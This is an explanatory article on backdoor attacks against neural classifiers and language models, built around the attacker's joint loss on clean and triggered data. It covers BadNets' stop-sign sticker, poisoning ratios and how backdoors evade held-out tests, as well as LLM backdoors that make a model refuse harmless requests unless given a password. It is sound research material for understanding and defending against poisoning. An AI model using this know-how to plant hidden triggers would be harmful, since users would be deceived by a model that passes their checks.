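# The backdoor attacker's objective as a joint loss on clean and triggered data

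## Backdoors in trained classifiers

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model, usually during training. The model works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in deep neural networks in 2017, and most research since then has studied classifiers, especially image classifiers.

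### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It labels the input with the class that has the highest probability. In a neural network, the probabilities also depend on the parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers written θ.

A loss function turns a classifier's output into a single number, which is small when the output fits the example's label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that label. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero (lecture notes, Duke University). Suppose a road-sign classifier with three classes gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "warning". If the label is "stop", the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.105. The loss is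 calculated from the given label whether or not that label is correct, so if the same photograph is labelled "speed limit", the loss rises to −ln 0.07, or about 2.66, even though the probabilities are unchanged.

Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss small over a collection of n labelled examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here f_θ is the classifier, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss. Nobody knows how to solve this exactly for a large network, so trainers compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the parameters a little the opposite way, many thousands of times. For cross-entropy, the gradient is simple at the network's output, where each class has a raw score that the network converts into a probability. The gradient for each score is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class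 is the label. With the label "stop" in the example above, the gradients are −0.10, 0.07 and 0.03. One step of size 1 on the scores alone raises the probability of "stop" from 0.90 to about 0.913 and reduces the loss to 0.091. With the label "speed limit", the gradients are 0.90, −0.93 and 0.03, so the first two are much larger and have the opposite sign. Examples that the model already fits therefore barely change it, while a few examples that contradict its current predictions can change it a good deal.

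A low training loss proves little by itself, because a network with enough parameters can memorise its examples. The standard check is a held-out test, in which the user keeps some labelled examples out of training and counts how many the finished model labels correctly. Notes from the University of Cambridge compare the two measures. The number of mistakes has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in θ usually leaves it unchanged, so trainers minimise cross-entropy and hope that the mistakes fall with it. The held-out test estimates only how the model does on inputs like those in the test, so if no test input carries the trigger, a good score doesn't show how the model handles inputs that do.

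### The stop sign and the sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited that gap in *BadNets*. They used a system that detects traffic signs in images from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs, with 8,612 American images for training. Acting as a dishonest firm to which a user had outsourced the training, they added copies of training images with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note pasted onto the sign. In one set of attacks, they labeled the stop signs with stickers "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present.

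Two metrics are used to evaluate the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly, which is what an unsuspecting user would measure. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, exclude inputs of the target class from the attack success rate. Otherwise, in a ten-class problem with equally sized classes, an accurate model that ignored the trigger would score about 10% by labelling the target class correctly.

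Gu and colleagues trained one network for each of three stickers:

| Sticker used in training | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

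Gu and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' average accuracy as comparable to the honest network's and good enough to pass a user's test, which seems fair for the yellow square and the flower. But accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, fell in all three networks, by 12 points for the bomb. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed. With only one network per sticker, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the attack and how much from chance variation in training.

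A sticker also covers part of the sign, so it could cause some mistakes without any backdoor. A second set of attacks, in which the triggered signs carried a random wrong label, aimed only to make the network fail. When the signs carried a yellow square, the honest network's accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy was 1.3%. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from the training rather than the sticker itself. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a physical trigger can work.

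One set of backdoor experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which a network without a backdoor was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was a small bright mark in a corner that is always dark in the original images. In 90 separate attacks, one for each ordered pair of different digits, the network was trained to classify triggered images of one digit as the other. Error on images without the trigger rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some attacks it fell slightly. Error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, never exceeded 0.09%. A further attack moved every digit up by one, so the target label depended on the correct label. It succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images, and average error on images without the trigger was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor.

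Summaries usually quote these results together. Guo and colleagues, for example, report 10% of the data poisoned, attack success above 99%, and a 0.17% drop in clean accuracy. That is fair as history, but the figures come from more than one experiment. The 0.17% is the largest drop among the 90 attacks on single digits, while the 10% comes from a separate comparison of how much poisoned data to use. The journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, plots that comparison at 10%, 33% and 50% of the training set. As the share of triggered images increased, error on triggered images fell and error on clean images rose. The attack still worked at 10%, the smallest share plotted.

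The attacker has to fit both the normal and the backdoored behaviour into the parameters of the network the user asked for. Adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first would be easier, but the user has specified the architecture and would notice the extra part. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the backdoored digit network that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, but three groups of units in its last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present. Ordinary training had produced something like the separate trigger detector without anyone designing it.

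### What a backdoor is not

Other attacks can also make a classifier mislabel a stop sign with a sticker on it. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker leaves the model as it is and searches for an alteration that fools it, which commonly means querying the model many times. Evtimov and colleagues had already done this for stop signs, looking for sticker patterns that an unmodified classifier would misread. A backdoor attacker can choose the pattern first, because access to training lets them make the model respond to it. In *Poisoning attacks*, a set of lecture notes, Severi and Oprea (2021) describe the difference in terms of effort. The backdoor attacker must do a lot of work at training time, but afterwards the same pattern works on any sign.

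Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Backdoor Learning*, argue that backdoors differ in cause from adversarial examples, which don't require access to training. The two attacks can seem identical when a single adversarial perturbation works on many inputs. But adversarial examples exploit places where a model and a person judge an input differently, whereas a backdoor exploits the model's capacity to learn a link between the trigger and the target label. Gu and colleagues had earlier made a related argument that curing adversarial examples would leave backdoors in place, because neural networks are meant to pick out properties of an input and treat them specially. Li and colleagues also cite experiments by Weng and colleagues in which training a model to resist adversarial examples may have made it more vulnerable to backdoors.

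The word "poisoning" can also confuse, because it refers to both a method and a family of aims. The method is tampering with training data, which is how Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors. But much of the older work on poisoning aimed to make the model worse in general or on a whole class. Gu and colleagues discuss one such attack, by Shen and colleagues, which also poisoned 10% of the data and made a model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. A held-out test would expose this attack, since the model misclassifies ordinary members of that class. A backdoor attacker needs a model that performs well enough for the user to accept and deploy it.

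Some poisoning attacks also keep general accuracy high but use no trigger. They may make the model fail on a few inputs chosen beforehand or, as Severi and Oprea describe, on a whole subpopulation of inputs, while leaving the rest alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists evasion (its name for attacks with adversarial examples), targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate violations of a model's integrity. It puts attacks that degrade the model as a whole under availability. It also lists backdoor poisoning among the attacks on generative systems.

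### Why researchers wanted a formal objective

The description "behaves normally except when the trigger is present" is enough to recognise a backdoor but not to compare two of them. Guo and colleagues describe another MNIST attack from 2017, in which the triggering inputs were digits printed in a computer font, mixed in among the handwritten ones. The attack poisoned 1.4% of the data and reached 99.2% attack success, with clean accuracy of 97.72% against 97.97% for a model without the backdoor. Compared with BadNets, it used far less poisoned data, lost slightly more clean accuracy than the worst of the 90 digit attacks, and used a different kind of triggered input. Deciding which attack is better requires specifying which inputs count, what output the attacker wants on them, and how much a lost point of clean accuracy matters. Li and colleagues offer their survey's unified framework partly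 for this purpose.

Assumptions about what the attacker controls also need care. A firm that runs the training can easily poison 10% of the data. Severi and Oprea call that share very large, and an outsider who has to slip images into someone else's dataset would struggle to reach it. In some of the MNIST attacks, Gu and colleagues also had to change the step size or the number of examples per step before training would converge. Only an attacker who runs the training can do that, so the success of all 90 attacks applies only to that kind of attacker. Guo and colleagues argue that a proper security analysis must first describe rigorously who controls what.

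A defence that works well for someone who trains their own model may be useless to someone who receives a finished one. The person training the model can search the data for suspicious examples before using them. The recipient doesn't have that data, so they must examine the model itself or screen inputs as they arrive.

Gu and colleagues set two formal goals for the attacker. The model's accuracy on the user's held-out data must reach a threshold that the user sets, and the model must label every triggered input differently from an honestly trained model. Both conditions depend only on final labels, so they define when an attack has succeeded but provide no useful gradient for training. Li and colleagues therefore replace each count of mistakes with a loss such as cross-entropy, as ordinary training does for the same reason.

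## The joint loss, term by term

With a loss in place of each count of mistakes, the attacker's two goals fit into one function of the parameters, the joint loss:

J(θ) = (1−φ) · E[ ℓ( f_θ(x), y ) ] + φ · E[ ℓ( f_θ(T(x)), η(y) ) ]

As before, f_θ is the classifier, ℓ is its loss, and E is the average over ordinary inputs x with their correct labels y. The first average is the clean term, which honest training minimises. The second is the backdoor term. In it, the trigger function T turns x into a triggered input, for instance by pasting a yellow square onto a photographed road sign, and the target rule η turns the correct label into the output the attacker wants. If the attacker has one fixed target label, η(y) is that label for every y. The poisoning fraction φ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes only θ, although some attackers also search for a good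 T.

The model gave the earlier photograph of a stop sign a probability of 0.90 for "stop" and 0.07 for "speed limit". An attacker who wants "speed limit" whenever a sticker is present might set φ to 0.05. If adding the sticker doesn't change the model's probabilities, the clean loss is 0.105, the backdoor loss is 2.66, and the weighted sum is 0.233. If the sticker instead raises the probability of "speed limit" to 0.80, and the output for the plain photograph stays the same, the backdoor loss falls to 0.223 and the sum to 0.111. Learning the backdoor cuts the joint loss by more than half, although triggered images carry only a twentieth of the weight.

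Minimising J takes no special training procedure. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who picks each training example with a fixed probability, adds the trigger and changes the label. The average loss over the resulting mixture is the weighted average of the losses on its clean and triggered parts, so anyone who trains on this data in the ordinary way minimises J without knowing it. The paper assumes two classes and a trigger that shifts every input by the same amount, but the argument here holds without either assumption.

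### One objective in several notations

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 examples in a training set carry the trigger and the attacker's label. The average loss then gives the clean term a weight of 0.95 and the backdoor term a weight of 0.05. Dividing by 0.95 changes the value of J but not the parameters that minimise it, and leaves

clean term + λ · backdoor term, with λ = 500/9,500 ≈ 0.053.

In general, λ = φ/(1−φ), or equivalently φ = λ/(1+λ). Equal weights (λ = 1) therefore correspond to φ = 0.5, or one triggered example for every clean one.

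It can matter whether the attacker adds triggered images or replaces clean ones with them. Starting from 10,000 clean images, 500 triggered images give λ = 0.05 if they are added and about 0.053 if they are replacements. With 5,000 triggered images, λ is 0.5 if they are added and 1 if they are replacements, and a paper could reasonably describe either as 50% poisoning.

The published objectives are more alike than they look. Guo and colleagues add the losses on the clean examples to the losses on the poisoned ones. They put no explicit weight on either sum, but the larger set contributes more, which weights it implicitly. Li and colleagues start from error rates. Their standard risk is the chance that the model mislabels an ordinary input, and their backdoor risk is the chance that a triggered input doesn't get the attacker's label. They add a perceivable risk, the chance that a person or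 machine detects the triggered input, which matters only when the attacker is also choosing the trigger. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the clean and backdoor losses equal weight. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) puts an adjustable weight on the backdoor loss for language models.

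| Version | Objective | Weight λ on the backdoor term |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Sum of clean losses + sum of poisoned losses | φ/(1−φ), from the sizes of the two sets |
| Li and colleagues | Standard risk + λ₁ · backdoor risk + λ₂ · perceivable risk | λ₁, which is φ/(1−φ) for BadNets, with λ₂ = 0 |
| Ge and colleagues | Clean loss + backdoor loss | 1 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Clean loss + λ · backdoor loss | Any value the attacker chooses |

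Ge and colleagues use the equal-weight formula only to contrast ordinary backdoor attacks with their own method, which does not change the training. Taken literally as a description of data poisoning, the formula would mean that half of the training set carried the trigger. It is better read as a list of the two tasks than as a statement of their relative weights.

The language-model version is also ambiguous. Mahmoud and colleagues average over one merged dataset, but every term of their sum needs both a clean and a triggered example. If the trainer draws equal numbers of each, their λ is the λ defined above. If the trainer goes through the merged data and multiplies each triggered loss by λ, the actual weight is λ·φ/(1−φ), which is only 0.105 when λ is 2 and 5% of the data is poisoned.

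### How much a low joint loss guarantees

If a classifier gets an example wrong, it gives some other class at least as much probability as the label, so the label's probability is at most one half. The loss on that example is then at least −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693. Since no loss is negative, if the average loss is L, the error rate is at most L/ln 2.

Now suppose that J = 0.02 and φ = 0.05. The clean term can't exceed 0.02/0.95, or about 0.021, which caps clean error at 3.0%. The backdoor term can be as high as 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, which lets the model fail on up to 58% of triggered inputs. An attacker who looked only at the small value of J could have an attack that fails more often than it works. The same J gives quite different guarantees at other poisoning fractions:

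| φ | λ | Clean error, at most | Failures on triggered inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 2.9% | No limit below 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 3.0% | 58% |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 3.2% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

No model can reach both limits in a row at once, because both kinds of error count toward the same joint loss of 0.02. The 58% is also a contrived worst case, since the model must give the target label almost half of the probability on every triggered input that it gets wrong. If a model confidently ignores the trigger and gives the target label a probability of only 0.01, the loss on each failure is 4.6, and a backdoor term of 0.4 allows failures on at most 8.7% of triggered inputs. Still, to guarantee 99% success at φ = 0.05 from the joint loss alone, an attacker would need J below 0.00035.

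*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) also makes the clean half of this argument. It bounds the clean risk of a model trained with k poisoned samples out of n by the risk on the poisoned distribution divided by 1−k/n. For one poisoned sample in 10,000, the bound is 1.0001 times the risk on the poisoned distribution. When nearly all of the training data is clean, a low joint loss therefore practically ensures a low clean term, but it doesn't ensure a low backdoor term.

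An attack can succeed even when its loss is high. In the traffic-sign attack with random wrong labels, each triggered sign could be given either of two wrong labels. If both were equally likely, no model could predict which one a new sign would get, so the backdoor term on new signs could never fall below ln 2. The attack still succeeded, since the network correctly labelled only 1.3% of the signs that had the yellow square.

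The backdoor term also covers triggered inputs that already belong to the target class, which attack success rate leaves out. With ten equal classes, these are a tenth of all triggered inputs. If the model labels all of them as the attacker wants, every failure comes from the other nine-tenths, so a 58% failure rate over all triggered inputs becomes 64% over the inputs that attack success rate counts. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) states the attacker's condition only for "eligible" triggered inputs, a restriction that can exclude those already in the target class.

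Whether a clean error of 3% is good enough depends on the task. In the BadNets experiments, the network trained on clean data had an error rate of 0.5% on handwritten digits and 10% on traffic signs, so a backdoored model with 3% error would look suspicious on the digits but very good on the signs. Formal definitions therefore tend to compare the backdoored model with one trained on clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) requires about the same performance on clean inputs whether or not the training set contains the attacker's examples. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's risks on clean and triggered data both stay within a constant factor of the clean-trained model's risk on clean data as the training set grows. The joint loss doesn't include the performance of a clean-trained model, so its value alone can't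 be used to check either condition.

### From the training set to new inputs

The averages in J can be taken over the training examples, which are all that trainers can use, or over all the inputs the model may receive, which is what matters to the attacker. A network that memorised its data could give the attacker's label to 500 particular training pictures, while the trigger would have no effect on any other picture.

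In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) derived bounds that connect a model's error on the poisoned training set to its error on new inputs. They studied clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to examples of the target class and leaves their labels correct. Let α be the share of the target class that the attacker poisons. With high probability, the model's error on new clean inputs is at most (4−2α)/(1−α) times its error on the poisoned training set, plus a remainder that shrinks as the training set grows. In a set of 10,000 examples with ten equal classes, 500 poisoned examples are half of the target class, so α is 0.5 and the multiplier is 6. If the training error is 1%, the bound on new clean inputs is 6% plus the remainder.

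The remainder is the weak point because it grows with the network's width and depth. For a network 64 units wide and 18 layers deep, with ten classes and 50,000 training examples, its main part is about 16, leaving out the allowance for poisoning and an unspecified constant factor. The bound shows which quantities matter, but it gives no usable figure for a network of that size because an error rate can't exceed 1.

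Failures on triggered inputs are harder to bound. If the target label is "cat", clean-label poisoning puts triggered cats into the training set but no triggered dogs. A model can fit those examples perfectly by recognising cats and still ignore the trigger on a dog. The training set covers only the part of the backdoor term in which the attacker's label is already correct. Yu and colleagues can still bound the failures on new triggered inputs, but only if, roughly, the trigger misleads a network trained on clean data, looks similar from one input to the next, and acts as a shortcut that a network can learn without the rest of the image.

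Under those conditions the bound depends on 1/α times the average cross-entropy on the poisoned training set, so a smaller poisoned share gives a weaker guarantee. Yu and colleagues point out that the bound uses the loss, not the number of training mistakes. They argue that the network therefore has to learn the poisoned examples very well, not just label them correctly. An example that a two-class model barely gets right still has a loss of nearly 0.69, about the same as one it barely gets wrong.

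### Target rules and text responses

In the MNIST attack that moved every digit up by one, η(3) is 4 and η(4) is 5. Corallo and colleagues, who also use a rule η(y) for the attacker's labels, call this kind of attack all-to-all. They call an attack with one fixed label all-to-one.

An attack on a single class needs a more careful definition. If the attacker wants triggered 3s to be classified as 5s and trains on triggered 3s alone, the backdoor term averages only over 3s, and nothing in J determines how the model classifies a triggered 7. The attacker could instead include triggered images of every digit, with η(3) = 5 and η(y) = y for the rest. Classifying a triggered 7 as a 5 then increases the loss. Both objectives fit the description "3 becomes 5 when the trigger is present", but a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

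The target must also be an output that the model can give. Corallo and colleagues tested systems in which a neural network recognises concepts in an image and a fixed logical program computes the answer from them. These systems were more robust than ordinary networks when the attacker's target broke the program's rules, but offered only limited protection when the attacker merely wanted wrong answers. If the program adds two digits, for example, it gives 19 a probability of zero for every θ, so the backdoor term for that target is infinite however much data the attacker poisons. The term can be finite for a target of 12, because two digits can add up to 12.

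In a language model, x is a prompt and y is a response made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives a probability for each next token, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ℓ = −ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − ln p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 has a loss of about 0.38. The target rule now produces a response instead of a label, and it may depend on both the prompt and the ordinary response.

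When the loss is summed over tokens, response length affects the balance between the terms. Suppose again that 500 of 10,000 examples are triggered, but that clean responses have 200 tokens each and triggered responses have 10. The triggered responses then contain 5,000 tokens in total, and the clean responses contain 1.9 million. If each term is written as an average loss per token, λ is 0.0026, rather than the 0.053 obtained by counting examples. Two attacks with the same poisoning fraction can therefore give the triggered term very different weights.

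The ln 2 argument also applies to the total loss on a response. If that loss is below ln 2, every token in the response has a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most likely token will reproduce the response exactly. But attackers seldom need the exact wording. Mahmoud and colleagues counted explicit refusals for a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, and used LlamaGuard3, a model that screens text, to judge harmful answers. Many different responses can pass either test, so the particular response in the training data may be improbable even when the attack nearly always works.

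One of the backdoors they studied reverses the usual pattern. The model refuses ordinary requests and answers helpfully only when the prompt contains a password. The joint loss still applies, with refusals as the ordinary responses and helpful answers as the attacker's target, although here users would object to the "clean" behaviour. The formula pairs two kinds of input with two desired outputs and doesn't specify which output is harmful.

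### Triggers that nobody planted

J does not require the trigger to preserve an input's meaning. If T replaced every photograph with a picture of a speed-limit sign, an accurate model with no backdoor would output the target label, "speed limit", each time, and both terms would be low. A definition of a backdoor must therefore also require the target label to be wrong for the triggered input. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) requires the attacker's labels to differ from the true ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) requires that a person would still put the triggered input in its original class.

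Even then, models that nobody has tampered with can qualify. Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 of what they call natural backdoors, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the single word "tomatoes" could change the classification of 90% of the test samples. Ge and colleagues built triggers from clean training data alone. On untampered models, these succeeded 97.5% of the time on average for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and 70.3% for ImageNet.

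Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", because "tennis ball" is one of its classes and the ball is strong evidence for it. They also planted a similar backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats might well have had the same effect. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell a planted trigger from an ordinary feature.

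A backdoor attacker chooses T before setting the model's parameters, whereas someone looking for a natural backdoor takes the parameters that honest training produced and searches for a T that works on them. Both can end up with a model and a trigger that give the same low value of the joint loss J, so that value can't be used to tell whether the trigger or the parameters came first.

Researchers disagree about how much this history matters. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) stresses that anyone can potentially exploit natural adversarial examples, while its planted backdoors work only for someone who holds a secret key, which cryptography protects. A malicious trainer could plant such a backdoor even if honest training were guaranteed to produce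 a model without adversarial examples. The disagreement is partly about different attacks, since a trigger like a yellow square on a stop sign needs no key and works for anybody who notices it.

### Models that already give the target label

A model that labels everything "speed limit" has a backdoor term of zero for that target and an attack success rate of 100%, although the trigger does nothing. The problem shows up in the clean term, because the model gets every other class wrong. A weaker bias toward the target label is harder to spot. Suppose a model labels 15% of stop signs "speed limit" without the sticker and 90% with it. The attack success rate is 90%, but the sticker raised the rate by only 75 percentage points.

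The natural remedy is to test the same model on the same signs without the sticker, and an honestly trained model on the signs with it. J includes neither measurement. The formal goal in *BadNets* does compare the model with an honestly trained one, but it requires their labels to differ, so the attack counts as a failure on any sign that the honestly trained model would already have misread as the attacker wanted.

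### Ownership watermarks

A model's owner can use the same joint loss to recognise stolen copies. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images, gave each a random label, and trained networks on these images and the ordinary data, using the same loss function for both. To test a suspected copy, the owner runs it on the images and counts how many of the secret labels it returns. A ten-class model that was not trained on the images should match about ten labels by chance.

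| Network | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Secret labels matched | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Secret labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 93.42% | 7% | 74.01% | 1% |
| Watermark from the start of training | 93.81% | 100% | 73.67% | 100% |
| Watermark added to a finished network | 93.65% | 100% | 73.62% | 100% |

These results would be excellent for an attacker because clean accuracy barely changed and every secret input produced the chosen output. The watermarked CIFAR-10 networks scored slightly higher on ordinary images, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

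This watermark is easier to learn than the usual backdoor because the secret images form a fixed list. The network can memorise them and doesn't have to recognise a trigger on inputs it has never seen. Adi and colleagues added two of the images to every batch, the group of examples used for one training step. The value of φ therefore depends on how often the secret images enter the loss, not on how many of them exist. With 98 ordinary images in each batch, two secret ones would give φ = 0.02, however large the training set.

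*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses something closer to a trigger function. Its secret inputs combine samples from two classes in a way that only the owner knows, and carry the label of a third class. The objective is a weighted sum of a loss for the ordinary task, a loss for the watermark, and a loss that keeps other combinations of the same classes from triggering the watermark. An algorithm adjusts the weights. The watermark is meant to catch thieves who train a new model on the original model's outputs. In such copies, the secret inputs produced the owner's label 83.25% of the time on average, well above the 30% that Lv and colleagues treat as a sign of theft.

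An owner and an attacker could thus minimise the same function and end up with identical parameters. Given T, η and the inputs that count, the joint loss measures how closely a model follows the two desired behaviours. It doesn't determine whether the hidden response is an attack, which depends on what the response is for and whether the people who rely on the model have agreed to it. A car label on an abstract image is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a buyer might still object if the seller never mentioned it.

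Tests on the model can't establish those facts, so other evidence is needed. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels before any dispute. The commitment keeps them secret until the owner reveals them and prevents later changes. If a suspected copy then returns the committed labels, the owner can show that they chose those inputs in advance and didn't search the model for mistakes. The commitment is evidence of who planted the response, but only an agreement with the user can show that the owner had permission.

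## Weighing clean accuracy against the backdoor

Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to give up any clean accuracy for the backdoor, whatever positive value λ takes. Suppose no triggered input is identical to an ordinary one, and the model is flexible enough to give any output on any input. The best output then depends only on the correct labels for an ordinary input, and only on the attacker's labels for a triggered one. Changing λ multiplies the loss on every triggered input by the same number, so it doesn't change which output minimizes the loss.

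The argument also works for whole models. If parameters θ* minimise both the clean term and the backdoor term, they also minimise clean term + λ · backdoor term for every λ > 0. Any parameters that tie with θ* must match it on both terms, so every positive weight has the same ideal solutions. Only λ = 0 is different, because nothing then constrains the model on triggered inputs.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* bounds a poisoned model's clean risk using the gap between the trained model and the best model for the poisoned data, and the gap between that best model and the best model for clean data. If triggered and ordinary inputs never coincide, the two best models give the same output for every ordinary input. Any clean accuracy lost to the attack must then be due to the limits of the network, the data or the training.

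### What the weight changes during training

λ still affects how the model reaches the solution. The road-sign classifier gave the photograph of a stop sign a probability of 0.07 for "speed limit", with or without the sticker. The gradient for the "speed limit" score is therefore 0.07 on the plain photograph and −0.93 on the one with the sticker, which carries the attacker's label. A part of the network that responds only to the sticker receives 0.05 × −0.93, or about −0.047, when φ is 0.05. When φ is 0.10 it receives twice as much, so it starts learning the backdoor twice as fast.

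Parts of the model that respond the same way to both photographs receive the weighted sum of the two gradients. With φ = 0.05 the sum is 0.02, so a training step lowers the "speed limit" score on both photographs. With φ = 0.10 the sum is −0.03, so the step raises the score on both, including the plain stop sign. A larger weight can therefore reduce clean accuracy somewhat early in training, though the model can recover it once it distinguishes the sticker.

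Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested how long the effects of weights last in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, although they weighted classes rather than triggered examples. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded over many passes through the data. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. Agreement was easier for the weighted models because each of their predictions was a majority vote of nine networks, but the comparison gives no sign that the weights still mattered.

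Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so a network that already labels every training example correctly can keep reducing the loss by making its scores larger. If a linear model can separate the classes, this pushes its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account for deep networks. However, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that the weights do affect a linear classifier's final boundary if the loss falls off polynomially, rather than exponentially as cross-entropy does.

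In practice, training often stops long before the loss weights cease to matter. BERT, a language model, is usually fine-tuned for three or four passes over the data, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before its predictions settled under extreme weights. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) also preserved some of the weights' effect. On simpler synthetic data, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the effect vanished when a straight boundary could separate the classes. Otherwise, the outcome depended on whether the model had the right form for the data.

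Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, and that reweighting the loss to compensate didn't undo it. This is a reason to be cautious about the formula λ = φ/(1−φ), which equalizes the average losses but not the information in the data. A network can learn more from a hundred different triggered images than from one image with a hundred times the weight.

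### A trigger that occurs naturally

The two terms must conflict when the trigger also appears in ordinary inputs with other labels. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a classifier to label any film review as positive if it mentioned Ed Wood, a director notorious for bad films. Some reviews already contain his name, so they set off the backdoor without being altered. When one of these reviews is negative, the clean term and the backdoor term use different labels for the same text.

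Suppose 20 clean reviews in a training set contain the name, 8 of them positive, and the attacker adds 100 poisoned reviews with the name, all labelled positive. If the model can't distinguish the clean reviews from the poisoned ones, it has to give all 120 the same probability p of being positive. Their total loss is −108 ln p − 12 ln(1−p), which is smallest at p = 108/120 = 0.90. If 400 clean reviews contain the name, 160 of them positive, the same 100 poisoned reviews raise p to only 260/500 = 0.52. The attacker would need 2,000 poisoned reviews to reach 0.90.

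A common name also reduces clean accuracy more. Without the poisoned reviews, p would be 0.40 in both cases, so the model would label these reviews negative and get 8 of the 20 with the rare name and 160 of the 400 with the common name wrong. After the attack, it labels them all positive and gets 12 and 240 wrong, respectively. In a set of 10,000 clean reviews, accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points with the rare name and by 0.8 points with the common one.

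Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require inputs with a natural trigger to be a small subset of ordinary inputs. Their classifier's accuracy on the main task was 91.4% before the attack and 91.3% after it. They say it barely changed because few test reviews mention Wood. Accuracy on the backdoor task rose from 53% to 98%. The 53% presumably comes from reviews that a classifier without the backdoor would label positive anyway.

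A real classifier also uses the rest of the text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made their poisoned reviews by replacing a random part of an existing review with the name. A network that learned to recognise the awkward insertion could keep both loss terms low in training and still fail to respond to the name in a genuine review. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give two examples of unaltered negative reviews that the backdoored model labelled positive, so the network hadn't relied entirely on the insertion.

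### Pareto-optimal compromises

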